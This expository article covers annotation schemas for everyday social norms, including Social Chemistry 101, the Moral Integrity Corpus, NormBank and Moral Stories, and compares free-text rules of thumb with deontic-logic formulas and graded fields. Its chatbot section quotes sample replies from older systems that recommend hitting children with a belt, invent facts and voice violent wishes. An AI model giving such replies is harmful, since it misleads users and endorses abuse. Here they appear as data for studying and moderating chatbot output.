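# Semi-structured annotation schemas for rules of thumb and situational norms

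## What a semi-structured norm is

A semi-structured norm is a record of a social rule that combines a short statement in ordinary language with a set of fields that describe it. The statement might be "it is rude to run a blender at 5am". The fields might give the share of people who would agree, the act's legal status, and the circumstances that would change the verdict. Since 2020, researchers in natural language processing (the branch of computer science that deals with human language) have collected hundreds of thousands of these records, mostly from paid online workers, and used them to train and test language models. The format is a compromise between plain sentences, which can state almost any norm, and logical formulas, which have parts that can be combined according to rules.

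### One norm in three formats

"It is rude to run a blender at 5am" comes from Social Chemistry 101, a 2020 dataset that calls such a sentence a "rule of thumb" (RoT). A RoT is a short free-text norm made of a judgment ("it is rude") and an action ("run a blender at 5am"). Any English speaker can write one. A reader understands from the word "rude" that the fault is one of manners, not a crime, and that somebody within earshot is probably trying to sleep. But the reader has to guess whether the rule extends to 4am, a coffee grinder, or a farmhouse with no neighbours. A program has to infer both what "rude" implies and how far the rule extends, and would have to interpret every sentence in a collection just to pick out the rules about noise.

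The second version is a formula. Deontic logic, the logic of obligation, permission and prohibition, adds three operators to ordinary logic:

- O(p): p is obligatory.
- P(p): p is permitted, meaning that there is no obligation to avoid it, or ¬O(¬p).
- F(p): p is forbidden, meaning that there is an obligation to avoid it, or O(¬p).

One operator is enough to define the other two, a scheme that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) traces back through Leibniz to Ockham. The blender norm also needs its conditions, which go after a vertical bar:

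F(run blender | 5am ∧ people asleep nearby)

In words, running the blender is forbidden given that it is 5am and people are asleep nearby. In *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, a doctoral thesis on software agents that follow norms, Alcaraz (2026) writes a traffic rule the same way, as F(stop | on_road).

The bar replaces the plain if-then of logic, which gives the wrong results. A plain if-then counts as true whenever its if-part is false, so at noon both "if it is 5am, running the blender is forbidden" and "if it is 5am, running the blender is obligatory" are true. The philosopher Roderick Chisholm published the classic case in 1963. Jones ought to go and help his neighbours. It ought to be that if he goes, he tells them he is coming. If he does not go, he ought not to tell them. He does not go. The story is consistent, but its most direct translation into standard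 deontic logic yields both an obligation to tell the neighbours and an obligation not to. Logicians responded by giving conditional obligation its own notation. On one early reading, O(q | p) holds when q is true in all the best cases in which p is true, so the blender formula means that in the best early mornings with sleepers nearby, the blender stays off.

Chanin and Hunter (2023) translated rules from Social Chemistry 101 into logic in *Neuro-symbolic Commonsense Social Reasoning*. They point out that the formula makes checking easy, because an engineer can trace each step from rule to conclusion and can delete or amend a rule that misfires. They also describe the usual weakness, which is that symbols match only when they are identical. A rule about a "dad" does not apply to a "father" until someone adds the connection. Similarly, a rule about a blender does not apply to a food processor.

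F also omits the rudeness, which puts running the blender in the same class as burglary. In *Norms, Values, and other Ethical Constructs*, Sileno and Zurek (2026) model conduct as either complying with a norm or violating it. Bad manners come in degrees, and many people would say that one may run a blender at dawn but ought not to. Standard deontic logic cannot express that combination, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes in its discussion of acts that are permissible but less than one should do. F also adds information that the sentence lacked, since whoever wrote the formula had to decide that sleeping people are the reason for the rule.

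The third version is a record with text and fields. The illustrative record below uses kinds of field from more than one dataset.

| Field | Value | Kind of field |
|---|---|---|
| Rule of thumb | It is rude to run a blender at 5am | Free text |
| Judgment | It is rude | Free text |
| Action | Running a blender at 5am | Free text |
| Legality | Legal | Fixed list: legal, tolerated, illegal |
| Agreement | Most people | Five-step scale |
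| Conditions | Time is 5am AND housemate's behaviour is sleeping | Constraints |

The list of fields, with the values that each may take, is the schema. A field with a fixed list of values, such as legality, is an attribute. A single condition is a constraint, a term from the work of Ziems, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023), in *NORMBANK*, where a typical example is "PERSON's role is 'dentist'". (In NormBank the word "attribute" has a second, narrower use, for conditions about a person's properties, such as age.)

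With this record, a program can find every act that is legal but widely disliked without parsing a sentence, and the text still preserves the word "rude". However, the text and the fields can become inconsistent. "At 5am" appears in the action as a string and again among the conditions as a value, and nothing forces the two to match. If an editor changed the condition to noon, the sentence would still be about blenders at 5am. The fields also hold only what the schema's designer thought to include.

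### Why builders of AI systems want a middle format

*A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making* (2026) describes deontic logics as still the principal tool for formalising norms. But people usually have to write the formulas by hand, and Alcaraz adds that working out when a norm does not apply can be harder than writing the norm itself. Systems that learn norms from data, or from rewards and penalties, cope better with messy environments, but nobody can say with confidence what they have learnt or which norm they favour in a conflict. Sileno and Zurek find that most current work on AI alignment looks for values in a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) or in natural-language text, and that remarkably little of the formal research on norms has carried over. A record with fields is attractive here because a worker with no training in logic can fill it in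 and an engineer can read, sort and correct the result. In one recent design, *Grounded Normative Rule Generation with Structured Search* (2026), a language model writes norms for a simulated society as structured records, with slots for the trigger, the required or forbidden actions, and the evidence that would count. However, a model trained on a hundred thousand records stores what it learns in its weights, which are much harder to inspect than the records themselves.

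### Norms that give way to new facts

Most everyday norms hold only in ordinary circumstances. A norm is defeasible, or non-monotonic, when learning more about a case can overturn its verdict. In classical deduction, by contrast, a conclusion that follows from some premises still follows after one adds more. Piazza and Sabatini (2025), in *A Logic for Default Deontic Reasoning*, give an example from Plato's *Republic* in which one ought to return what one has borrowed, but perhaps not a weapon whose owner has since gone mad. They also formalise a religious rule with an explicit exception: a man who prays ought to wear tefillin (small leather boxes containing scripture), unless it is nighttime.

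In the blender example, the new fact might be that the house is empty. F(run blender | 5am) can hold while F(run blender | 5am ∧ house empty) fails, because the best mornings in an empty house need not be among the best mornings overall. An exception can also have exceptions, as when the house is empty but the wall is thin and the neighbours have a baby. A nine-word sentence can't list all of this. In *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms*, Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus (2026) consider it difficult, if not impossible, to list every exception in advance. Ziems and colleagues built NormBank around this dependence on circumstances. Its annotators supply contrasting circumstances for the same behaviour, so that drinking coffee is normal for a customer in a café but out of place for the barista on duty.

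### Compositionality and coverage

Logic offers compositionality, which a pile of sentences does not obviously offer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality* (2004) gives the standard definition, in which the structure of a complex expression and the meanings of its constituents determine the meaning of the whole. The idea also applies outside language. A red circle with a diagonal bar means "no" on signs against left turns, U-turns and trucks, so a driver who knows the parts can read a new combination at first sight. A record with fields can have constituents in this sense too. For norms, though, "compositional" covers three abilities that a schema may have separately, and each needs its own test.

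The connective test is whether conditions inside one norm combine by AND, OR and NOT. The blender norm might apply when it is 5am AND (a housemate is asleep OR a neighbour is asleep) AND NOT an emergency. English has words for all three connectives but can leave their grouping unclear. In "big dogs and cats", for example, the cats may or may not be big. Brackets remove the ambiguity. In an example from NormBank, spitting at a dentist's office is unexpected if the person is the dentist OR (a patient AND checking in), which presumably allows a patient in the chair to spit.

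Under the reuse test, a part of one norm must be usable unchanged in another. "A housemate is asleep" applies to drilling, phone calls and practising the trumpet, so a schema can store it once as a constraint and attach it to all three. Free text tends to fail this test because one annotator writes "at 5am", another "at the crack of dawn" and a third "while people are sleeping", and a reader has to interpret these phrases to see that they overlap.

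A schema passes the joint-verdict test if it has a rule that takes two norms that apply to the same case and gives a verdict. Olson and colleagues have such rules. They store each norm as a frame with a context, a behaviour and an evaluation (obligatory, optional or impermissible). In their example, a woman named Karli instructs an AI assistant about her medical data. If she allows the assistant to share her records but forbids it to tell her husband about her prescriptions, the narrower prohibition is an exception to the permission, whichever she gave first. If she first orders the assistant to tell her children about her health conditions and later forbids it to share her records at all, the later, broader prohibition cancels the order completely. Where Karli has given no instruction, the system uses a default that its designer has to choose. It makes sense to forbid disclosing private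 data by default and to allow walking or sitting down.

The verdicts on separate conditions do not always determine the verdict on their combination. Ziems and colleagues observe in a footnote that it is typically okay to drink soda while working, and okay for a waiter to drink soda, but not okay for a waiter to drink soda while working. The combined condition, "role is waiter AND behaviour is working", is an ordinary conjunction that would pass the connective test. But the two permissions never conflict with each other, so no rule for resolving conflicts could produce the prohibition, and someone who knows about waiters has to write it as a separate norm.

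Adding structure can reduce coverage, which is the share of everyday norms that a format can record without distortion. For example, a schema whose only verdicts were "forbidden" and "permitted" could record the blender norm, but it would misrepresent bad manners as an offence. Free text has the widest coverage of any written format, and each field that forces a choice from a list adds some order but risks some distortion. Ziems and colleagues also concede that some situations can't reasonably be expressed as a set of constraints, partly because the logic may be too hard for a person to formulate. Nobody has a full list of everyday norms, so any figure for coverage is relative to a sample.

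### The three founding datasets

Three datasets set the pattern for later work. According to Chanin and Hunter, the prompts for Social Chemistry 101 come from two Reddit forums where people confess or ask who was in the wrong, a corpus of very short stories, and the Dear Abby advice column. In *The Moral Integrity Corpus*, Ziems, Yu and colleagues (2022) applied rules of thumb to conversation. They put questions from another Reddit forum to three chatbots, BlenderBot, DialoGPT and GPT-Neo, and had annotators write rules that the replies followed or broke. NormBank reversed the procedure. Its annotators started with a setting and a behaviour, then devised circumstances that would make the behaviour expected, okay or unexpected. The language model GPT-3 wrote many of the behaviours.

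| Dataset | Year | Source material | Unit annotated | Size | Kinds of field |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social Chemistry 101 | 2020 | Reddit posts, short stories, advice column | Rule of thumb prompted by a one-sentence situation | 292,000 rules | Free text; attributes and scales, such as legality and agreement |
| Moral Integrity Corpus | 2022 | Reddit questions with chatbot replies | Rule of thumb about one question and reply | 99,000 distinct rules on 38,000 pairs | Free text; attributes and scales, such as severity; a rewritten reply |
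| NormBank | 2023 | Settings from a knowledge base and film scenes; roles and behaviours from GPT-3 | Behaviour in a setting under stated constraints | 155,000 norms | Three-way norm label; constraints joined by AND and OR |

Social Chemistry 101 uses "situation" to mean the one-sentence prompt that inspires a rule, whereas NormBank uses it to mean a set of conditions that hold at the same time.

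### Descriptive and prescriptive norms

A descriptive norm records what people in some group expect, while a prescriptive norm sets out what people ought to do. All three projects call their data descriptive. Ziems and colleagues explain that the rules in the Moral Integrity Corpus are meant to bring out the moral assumptions in a chatbot's reply and carry no authority as judgments. Users of NormBank must accept an agreement stating that its norms are not advice.

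The NormBank paper nevertheless places both earlier datasets among those that prescribe. Caleb Ziems is the first author of that paper and of the Moral Integrity Corpus, so he is to some extent disagreeing with himself. Much of the dispute is about grammar. A rule of thumb in the Moral Integrity Corpus has to contain a judgment such as "you should", which makes the sentence prescriptive, but recording that an annotator wrote it describes the annotator's view. NormBank avoids "should", but its labels are not purely descriptive. Ziems and colleagues define "expected" to include both what duty requires and what is very probable, and "unexpected" to include both the forbidden and the rare, so wearing a top hat to the bank and robbing the bank could both be labeled "unexpected".

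The difference matters when someone turns a record into a formula. F(run blender | 5am) is a prohibition, but the evidence for it is that one annotator found the act rude and guessed that most people would agree. The system's builder has to decide that this opinion should be enforced, and no field in the record contains that decision.

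## How a rule of thumb is written and taken apart

A record in Social Chemistry 101 starts with one sentence about somebody's life, such as "my roommate ran the blender at 5am". A paid worker reads the sentence and writes down a rule it brings to mind. A worker then splits the rule into a judgment and an action, identifies which people in the sentence it concerns, and grades it on several scales, including legality and agreement. The steps before grading largely determine what a program can find in the finished record.

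### From a situation to a rule

*Social Chemistry 101* (2020) has 104,000 of these situations, from Reddit, short stories and Dear Abby. In a slide presentation of the same title, Forbes, Hwang and colleagues give the samples "Asking my boyfriend to stop being friends with his ex", from the forum r/AmITheAsshole, and "Pushy party guests make themselves too much at home", from Dear Abby. Quarrels are common in this material because people rarely write to an advice column when everyone has behaved well.

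The situations are also very short. In *Follow the Norm*, Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues (2026) trained language models on the dataset's rules about fairness and cheating, whose situations averaged only 11 words. They judged this too little detail for training, so they had OpenAI's GPT-5 mini expand each situation into a scenario of about 250 words. These scenarios necessarily include many facts that no Reddit user reported.

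Workers mark the people in each situation. In the blender example, these are "my roommate" and the narrator, who counts as a character even when the word "I" doesn't appear in the sentence. When a worker later records whom a rule is about, they choose from the marked people.

The worker then writes one to five rules. Each rule must make sense to someone who has not seen the situation, and it must join a judgment to an action. It should be neither too vague nor too specific, and it may not simply reverse another rule. For the blender situation, these guidelines would exclude "She shouldn't have done that", which is unclear without the context. "It is bad to be inconsiderate" is too vague, and "It is rude to make a banana smoothie at 5am in a shared flat" is too specific. If a worker has already written that it is rude to make noise at night, the guidelines would also exclude a rule that it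 is polite to be quiet at night.

For this situation, Forbes and colleagues show the rule "it's rude to make loud noises while others are sleeping". The worker has replaced the appliance and the hour with the reason the noise is rude, which makes the rule more general than "it is rude to run a blender at 5am". Unlike the blender rule, it covers a drill at noon next door to a nurse sleeping after a night shift, and it doesn't cover a blender at 5am in a house where everybody is already up.

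The ban on inversions keeps workers from padding their lists, but anyone who needs a rule's opposite has to produce it. Nguyen and colleagues needed opposites for an experiment on norm-breaking models, so they gave GPT-5 mini the situation, rule and action fields and asked for contrasting rules and actions. In deontic logic, swapping F for P turns a prohibition into a permission, but the model's opposites required far more than changing one symbol. The norm-breaking scenarios were 2.3 times as long as the norm-following ones and used a vocabulary 3.9 times as large. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to the elaboration that a cynical reading of a norm requires. The two sets differed mainly in how much self-interest they expressed and hardly at all in how positive or negative they sounded.

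### Several rules for one situation

A worker may write several rules for one sentence because it usually contains more than one thing to judge. The paper's example, "punching a friend who stole from me", has four rules: it is unacceptable to injure a person, people should not steal, it is bad to betray a friend, and it is OK to want revenge.

The rules about injury and revenge concern the narrator, and the rules about theft and betrayal concern the friend. The betrayal rule also adds an interpretation, since the situation mentions a theft and a friendship but doesn't explicitly connect them. The rules about injury and revenge are in tension but don't strictly contradict each other, because a person can want revenge without injuring anyone.

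Most readers would probably say that the theft makes the punch easier to understand but doesn't make it right. That answer can't be derived from the four records. They share a situation, and each has its own judgment, but the schema has no rule for a joint verdict, since no field ranks one rule above another or marks one as an exception to another.

Forbes and colleagues present this variety as a strength. For the boyfriend and his ex, they show five rules from different points of view. One says that you may ask a partner to stop doing something that makes you uncomfortable. Another says that it isn't right to tell another person whom to spend time with. A careful reader could accept both, because asking differs from telling. But only the verbs mark that difference, so a program that used only the fields would find one approving and one disapproving rule about the same request. The rules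 fairly record how people talk about such cases, but whoever uses the data has to weigh them.

### Cutting the rule in two

The next step separates the judgment from the action being judged. In the noise rule, the judgment is "it's rude" and the action is "making loud noises while others are sleeping". Annotators can then answer later questions about the action alone, such as whether it is legal, which would be a strange question to ask about rudeness.

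Both halves are still free text, and the judgments vary a good deal. *TrustGPT* (2023), a benchmark for testing language models, sorts them into "good", "bad" and "okay". "You shouldn't", "it's wrong" and "it's rude" all count as bad, so these categories don't distinguish a wrong from a breach of manners. *TrustGPT* also counts "it's expected" as good, whereas Social Chemistry 101's own five-step scale of social judgment puts "expected" with "OK" on the neutral middle step, below "good".

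Workers also disagree about where to split a rule. In a copy of the dataset on Hugging Face, a website for sharing data and models, 22 workers each split the rule "Making dinner is economical as opposed to eating out." Another worker had written the rule for a situation that is a line from a short story, "After I cleaned everything, I made dinner and another mess."

| What the workers did | Workers | Example of a judgment | Example of an action |
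|---|---|---|---|
| Kept the comparison in the action | 14 | it's economical | making dinner as opposed to eating out |
| Left the comparison out | 2 | its economical | making dinner |
| Put the comparison in the judgment | 1 | as opposed to eating out | Making dinner is economical |
| Put the saving in the action and supplied another judgment | 5 | it's expected | making dinner being economical in comparison to eating out |

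The two workers who left out the comparison produced the tidiest records but lost part of the rule, because dinner at home is cheap only compared with something else. The five workers in the last row changed what was being judged. In most of their versions, the "action" is a fact about the price of food rather than something a person can do.

One of those five workers noticed the problem, or at least responded to it. Workers use the form to mark whether an action involves agency (something a person does) or experience (something that happens to a person). This worker chose experience, and the next six fields in that row, including legality, cultural pressure and the name of the person acting, are empty. The choice of where to cut a sentence can therefore determine whether half of the record is filled in.

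The rule is an awkward example because it is closer to a household tip than to a norm, and 19 of the 22 workers classified it only as advice, a plain description, or both. A sentence of the form "it's rude to do X" leaves much less room for choice. Still, the guidelines asked for a judgment and an action, and this rule appears to have both, though that becomes less clear when someone tries to separate them.

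### Connecting the rule to the people

Three more fields connect the rule to the people in the situation, which the project calls grounding. They record whom the rule addresses, who would perform the action, and whether that person is doing it. In the blender case, the natural answer to the first two is the roommate, and the answer to the third is yes, since according to the sentence the blender ran.

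The first two answers can name different people. Suppose a worker wrote "It's okay to expect your roommate to be quiet at night". The rule addresses the narrator, who expects the quiet. If the worker then gave the action as "being quiet at night", the roommate would be the one performing it.

The third field, "taking action", has five values: explicitly not, probably not, hypothetical, probable and explicit. Forbes and colleagues show the full form for the situation "Not wanting to be around my GF when she's sick", with the rule "It's kind to sacrifice your well-being to take care of a sick person". The narrator is the obvious choice for the person concerned, where the other options are the girlfriend and "no one listed". It is less clear whether he is taking care of her. Not wanting to be near her doesn't mean he stays away, so "probably not" seems a better answer than "explicitly not".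 In the dinner example, where the narrator plainly cooked, 19 of the 22 workers chose "explicit", one chose "probable", one chose "hypothetical" and one left the field empty.

Two fields together show how someone's behavior compares with the rule, which neither field shows alone. A bad judgment with "explicit" means that someone in the situation broke the rule, and a good judgment with "explicitly not" means that someone passed up a chance to do well. A program can work this out the same way for every record, without reading the text.

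However, the result holds only for that situation. The person field contains a pointer, such as "char-0", to a character marked in one sentence. It does not record the type of person, such as roommate or girlfriend. Someone who wanted every rule about what roommates owe each other would have to go back to searching the text, and would miss the noise rule because it never mentions roommates.

### The condition that stays inside the action

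Many rules include a condition as a third part, but the split has only two outputs. One of the paper's examples of an action is "being angry when your friend talks to someone you used to date", where everything from "when" onward is a condition. Because the schema has no field for the condition, it stays in the action, and every later answer applies to the whole phrase.

The same thing happens to the blender. "While others are sleeping" is the condition on which the noise rule depends, and it ends up in the same string as the noise. A formula would keep them apart:

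F(make loud noise | others sleeping)

The record is closer to this:

F(make loud noise while others sleeping)

The words are almost identical, but the second version has no bar and contains one indivisible action. If a sensor or a sentence establishes that others are sleeping, a program can match that fact to the condition in the first formula, but the second formula has no separate condition to match. The program also cannot attach the condition to another rule, so the schema fails the reuse test for conditions.

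English also has many ways of expressing a condition. Forbes and colleagues searched their rules for the letters "smok" and displayed five of the results. In one, "You should not smoke inside", the condition is a single adverb. Another allows you to ask someone not to smoke "in your car", a condition that involves both place and ownership. A third reads "Depending on where you live, there's nothing wrong with a little recreational smoke". Its opening phrase is part of neither the judgment nor the action, so a worker who splits the sentence has to put the phrase in one of them or drop it. Current language models can find most such phrases easily, but one reason for having fields was so that programs wouldn't have to interpret every sentence.

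Adding a condition field would not solve every case. Take the angry friend again and write the rule in the obvious way:

P(be angry | friend talks to your ex)

This formula permits too much, since it allows you to be angry with the postman whenever your friend is talking to your ex. In the English sentence, the "when" clause also identifies what the anger is about, and the formula loses that link. A logician could restore it with more notation, but an ordinary worker filling in a "condition" field probably would not. Social Chemistry 101 preserves the link by leaving the phrase whole. This choice improves coverage, but the schema gives up parts that can be combined.

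### When the thing judged is an answer

In the Moral Integrity Corpus, workers judge a question together with a chatbot's reply. Ziems and colleagues had three workers look at each pair independently and write one rule each, whereas a single Social Chemistry 101 worker might write five rules for a situation. Any conflicting rules for a pair in the Moral Integrity Corpus therefore come from different people.

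The instructions resemble the earlier ones but show more clearly what they exclude. In one training example, a villain has kidnapped your parents and will kill both unless you kill one. Asked what it would do, the chatbot replies that it would laugh. Ziems and colleagues accept the rule "It is wrong to laugh at your parents' death". They reject "It is wrong to be insensitive" because it is not specific enough, and "It is wrong to laugh like that" because nobody could understand it out of context. They also reject a version that describes the kidnapping and the choice, because its details fit only this case.

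A rule that applies to only one scenario is of little use in a collection, and a general rule needs fewer words. But instructions to reject overly specific rules also teach workers to remove circumstances, which determine when everyday norms stop applying. Some conditions are kept when they are short. In the qualifying test, the option "If you are hurt, you should not retaliate" seems to meet the guidelines, while another option, which repeats the school policy described in the question, looks too specific.

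Workers had to answer at least six of the seven test questions correctly. They then did a small trial batch in which a researcher checked every submission, and they moved on after at least four correct ones in a row. They could also search the rules in Social Chemistry 101 for examples, which probably helped its phrasing spread to the new collection. In the main round, the inspector checked only the rules, because workers who wrote good rules generally gave reasonable labels too.

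The corpus drops much of the earlier breakdown. A rule must still contain a judgment and an action, but the worker does not separate them, and no field records whom the rule addresses or who would act. The corpus instead has a field called reply alignment, which records whether the reply agrees with the rule, disagrees with it, or does neither. In the main example from Ziems and colleagues, someone asks whether the chatbot ever smokes marijuana illegally, and the chatbot replies, "I smoke it to relax. It helps my anxiety."

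| Rule of thumb | Does the reply agree? | What the label relies on |
|---|---|---|
| It is bad to use harmful substances | No | The belief that marijuana is harmful, which nobody states |
| It's okay to try recreational drugs | Yes | Treating smoking to relax as recreation |
| Breaking the law is wrong | No | The word "illegally", which appears only in the question |
| You should be able to use any kind of medical treatment that works | Yes | The remark about anxiety |

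The third row shows why the record has to include the question. The reply doesn't mention a crime. If a resident of a place where the drug is legal gave the same reply when asked how he unwinds, it would describe nothing illegal, and the label would have to change. The alignment field is most useful in the first two rows. A company that wanted a chatbot to discourage drug use and one that wanted it to be relaxed about the subject could use the same data, each selecting the rules it accepts. The fields don't indicate which of the four rules should take priority.

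A chatbot cannot smoke, so it cannot break a rule about smoking in the way a person can. GPT-Neo, one of the three systems, was not built for conversation, so Ziems and colleagues gave it an unfinished dialogue between two people with common first names, and it supplied the next line. It produced more than half of the pairs that passed their filters. When a worker marks a chatbot's reply as disagreeing with a rule, the most natural reading is that the reply describes forbidden conduct as if it were acceptable.

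In other records, the rule is about the act of speaking itself. When asked why so many horror films begin with a family moving house, one chatbot answered that most of these films are based on true stories. The worker's rule was "It is unhelpful to make up facts", which applies to the answer and not to anything done outside the conversation. In another example, a parent asks how to handle misbehaving children, and the chatbot recommends hitting them with a belt. The accepted rule is against abusing your kids, which the parent would do and the chatbot would only have encouraged. The alignment field has the same value, "disagree", for described conduct, advice and invented facts. Someone building a filter would want to treat these differently. The grounding fields in Social Chemistry 101 might have helped in the parent's case, since one of them records who would perform the action.

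Ziems and colleagues list several further ways in which conversation is harder to judge than a short narrative. One reply can hold two positions, as in "I do support our troops, but I don't support the war in Iraq", but the field allows only one label for each rule. A harmless sentence can become objectionable because of the question before it, as when "I discovered how much I love my sister" answers a question about the speaker's latest romantic interest. For some questions, such as which family member you would kill if you had to, any complete answer breaks a rule. The chatbots also sometimes said monstrous things for no reason. One of them, asked whether all life has equal value, said it looked forward to watching its dog kill the questioner's dog. This last difficulty was largely due to the systems of the time, which were far less capable than today's.

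Each worker also wrote a revised answer, a new reply to the question that either follows the worker's rule or stays neutral. Ziems and colleagues wanted a moderation system to be able to suggest better replies as well as block bad ones. In one example, a chatbot said it would kill the love of its life for a million dollars, and the revised answer was "No amount of money could convince me to kill my love". A script checked that each revision was grammatical, contained at least three different words and was not a copy of the rule.

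The revised answer is the field closest to a direct specification of how a system should behave, and each one is based on a single rule. For the marijuana question, a worker who thinks drugs are harmful would have the chatbot say that it doesn't smoke, while one who thinks recreational drugs are fine could leave the reply almost unchanged. Both revisions would follow the instructions. A model trained on all the revisions would therefore learn from answers based on different rules, and which rule its own answers followed would depend partly on how many workers held each view.

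### Structure in the story around the norm

*Moral Stories* (Emelin, Le Bras and colleagues, 2021) contains 12,000 seven-sentence stories based on rules from the earlier Social Chemistry 101. For each story, a worker chose one of three norms and wrote a situation and an intention for the main character. The worker then wrote two actions that would each achieve the intention, one that follows the norm and one that departs from it, and a consequence for each.

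In one story the norm is "It's expected to keep your pets on a leash". James has an energetic border collie and wants to tire her out. In one version he walks her on the leash for an hour, and she flops on the floor when they get home. In the other he lets her run free, and she jumps on a pedestrian, who threatens to call animal control. The situation and the goal are the same in both versions, so comparing them shows which feature of James's behaviour the norm is about. With only a rule and a judgment field, readers would have to work this out themselves.

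The norm itself is still a plain sentence, about eight words long on average. The pair of actions gives one example that follows the norm and one that departs from it, but no field records the boundary between them, so a reader still can't tell whether the leash is expected in James's own garden. The format also requires one action to depart from the norm even when the norm is not a requirement. In another story, the norm is "It is heroic to set someone free", and the main character is a US president who wants to lessen the punishment of a man imprisoned for possessing marijuana. A full pardon follows the norm. The action recorded as departing from it is shortening the man's sentence by three months, which is not heroic but is hardly wrong.

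## The scales that grade a rule

After separating the action, "running a blender at 5am", from the judgment, "it is rude", a worker on Social Chemistry 101 fills in most of the breakdown by choosing from lists. The lists cover how good or bad the action is, how many people would agree, whether the action is legal, and how much pressure people feel about it. For the blender, reasonable answers would be "bad", "75–90%", "legal" and "pressure against".

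### The questions on the form

*Social Chemistry 101* has eight graded fields. Three apply to the whole rule and five to the action alone.

| Field | Applies to | What the worker decides | Values, with some of the form's examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule category | Rule | Which category fits best | Morality/ethics; social norms; advice; "it is what it is" |
| Moral foundations | Rule | Which moral concerns fit best | Care/harm; fairness/cheating; loyalty/betrayal; authority/subversion; sanctity/degradation |
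| Anticipated agreement | Rule | What portion of people probably agree with the rule | Under 1%; 5–25%; about 50%; 75–90%; over 99% |
| Agency | Action | Whether a person controls the action or experiences it | Agency (doing the dishes); experience (being stuck in an earthquake) |
| Social judgment | Action | Which grade matches the rule's original judgment | Very bad (slashing tires); bad (littering); expected/OK (wearing clothes); good (driving a friend to the airport); very good (buying groceries for a struggling neighbor) |
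| Anticipated agreement | Action | What portion of people probably agree with that grade | The same five ranges |
| Legality | Action | How legal the action is where the worker lives | Illegal (theft); depends/tolerated (using a cellphone while driving); legal (coughing without covering one's mouth) |
| Cultural pressure | Action | How much pressure the worker, or people the worker knows, feel about it | Strong pressure against (harming an animal on purpose); pressure against (buying jewelry you can't afford); discretionary (reading before bed); pressure for (being honest); strong pressure for (wearing clothes in public) |

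Workers could assign any number of categories and foundations to a rule, including none. Forbes and colleagues introduced the categories to separate moral rules and social norms, which they wanted most, from tips and remarks such as "It is nice to be tall". They concede that the lines between categories are not always clear, and they used all four in their experiments. In the Hugging Face copy of the data, one worker classified "It's rude to refuse a meal someone made for you" as both a moral rule and a social norm.

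The agency field depends on whether the person has control. Feeling upset when someone calls you a name is an experience, but staying mad about it for two days counts as agency. As in the dinner example, choosing "experience" leaves the later action fields empty, so "It is understandable to feel smothered by a clingy partner" has no recorded social judgment, even though it contains one.

The ranges for agreement have gaps between them, so a worker who thinks 60% of people would agree has to choose "about 50%" or "75–90%". Forbes and colleagues accepted this because choosing from a few intuitive ranges is easier for workers than giving an exact percentage.

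The questions also refer to different groups of people. Social judgment represents the view of whoever wrote the rule, agreement is an estimate about people in general, and pressure is what the worker's own circle feels. Legality depends on where the worker lives, but a record identifies the worker only by number and gives no location. Two workers in different states could therefore give opposite answers about smoking marijuana and both be right, and someone using the data could not tell which law either had in mind.

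### Recording a view without sharing it

The worker who grades a rule in Social Chemistry 101 usually did not write it and may think it is wrong. Forbes and colleagues' main design decision for the scales was to tell workers to record the judgment the rule expresses instead of their own, and to record any dissent under anticipated agreement.

The form's example of a view that almost nobody holds is "Murdering people is great". A worker following the instructions would grade the action "very good", to match the sentence, and choose "under 1%" for agreement. If workers gave their own verdicts, they would choose "very bad", which would contradict the sentence. Grading the view as written keeps it in the data, and the low agreement rating marks it as fringe, so a program can select or exclude such views.

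The instruction gives workers no place to record their own opinion, though. Forbes and colleagues describe the agreement field as the way to mark disagreement, but the question is about what other people think. A vegetarian grading "It's okay to eat meat" should answer that most people agree, even if they personally object.

Some workers seem to have given their own verdict anyway. In the Hugging Face copy, one worker estimated that 75–90% of people would agree with the rule "It is okay to not want to randomly make new friends," then graded the action as bad and estimated that about half of people would agree with that grade. The two estimates conflict, because if at least 75% of people think something is okay, no more than 25% can think it is bad. Workers usually gave the same answer to both agreement questions, but asking both makes mismatches like this one visible.

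### Multiplying judgment by agreement

To plot their data, Forbes and colleagues converted the scales to numbers and combined two of them:

x = j × a

Here j is the social judgment, from −2 (very bad) to 2 (very good), and a is the anticipated agreement with that judgment, from 0 (under 1%) to 4 (over 99%). Their product x runs from −8, for actions that nearly everyone considers very bad, to 8, for actions that nearly everyone considers very good. Cultural pressure is rated separately, from −2 (strong pressure against) to 2 (strong pressure for). Three rules from the Hugging Face copy illustrate these scales.

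| Rule | Judgment of the action | Agreement | Product | Pressure | Legality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| You shouldn't hit someone just because they said something you don't like | −2 | 4 | −8 | −2 | Illegal |
| It's good to throw parties for others | 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 | Legal |
| You should report someone that is abusing kids | 0 | 4 | 0 | 2 | Legal |

The multiplication moves contested judgments towards the middle. If only about half of people thought hitting someone over words was very bad, the product would be −2 × 2 = −4.

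Forbes and colleagues warn in a footnote that strict statisticians would object to plotting these values as numbers, and still more to multiplying them. They offer the plots as illustrations and make no quantitative claims from them. The objection is that both scales are ordinal, so their steps have an order but no fixed size. For example, "very bad" with 50% agreement and "bad" with over 99% agreement both multiply to −4. If "very bad" counted as −3, which would preserve the order and fit the workers' answers equally well, the first product would be −6 and the two would no longer tie.

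The zero point causes another problem. "Murdering people is great" would score 2 × 0 = 0, the same as an uncontroversial rule that it's okay to read before bed. Nearly everyone rejects the first rule, which is good evidence that they think murder is bad, but the formula cannot give a negative score to a favorable judgment that people reject.

### What the plots show

The first plot has the product on the horizontal axis and cultural pressure on the vertical axis. Most of the data lie along a line from the bottom left, where people condemn an action and feel strong pressure against it, to the top right, where they praise it and feel strong pressure to do it. Illegal acts cluster at the bottom left, as does the rule about hitting.

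Forbes and colleagues were more interested in actions whose moral judgment and pressure don't match. Some actions are judged good or bad but carry no pressure, like throwing parties. Others are marked morally neutral in the judgment field but carry strong pressure, like reporting child abuse.

The second plot has judgment on one axis and agreement on the other, with color showing pressure. Pressure follows judgment where agreement is high but diverges from it where agreement is low. At low agreement, some good and bad actions are discretionary, and some neutral ones carry strong pressure, often against the action.

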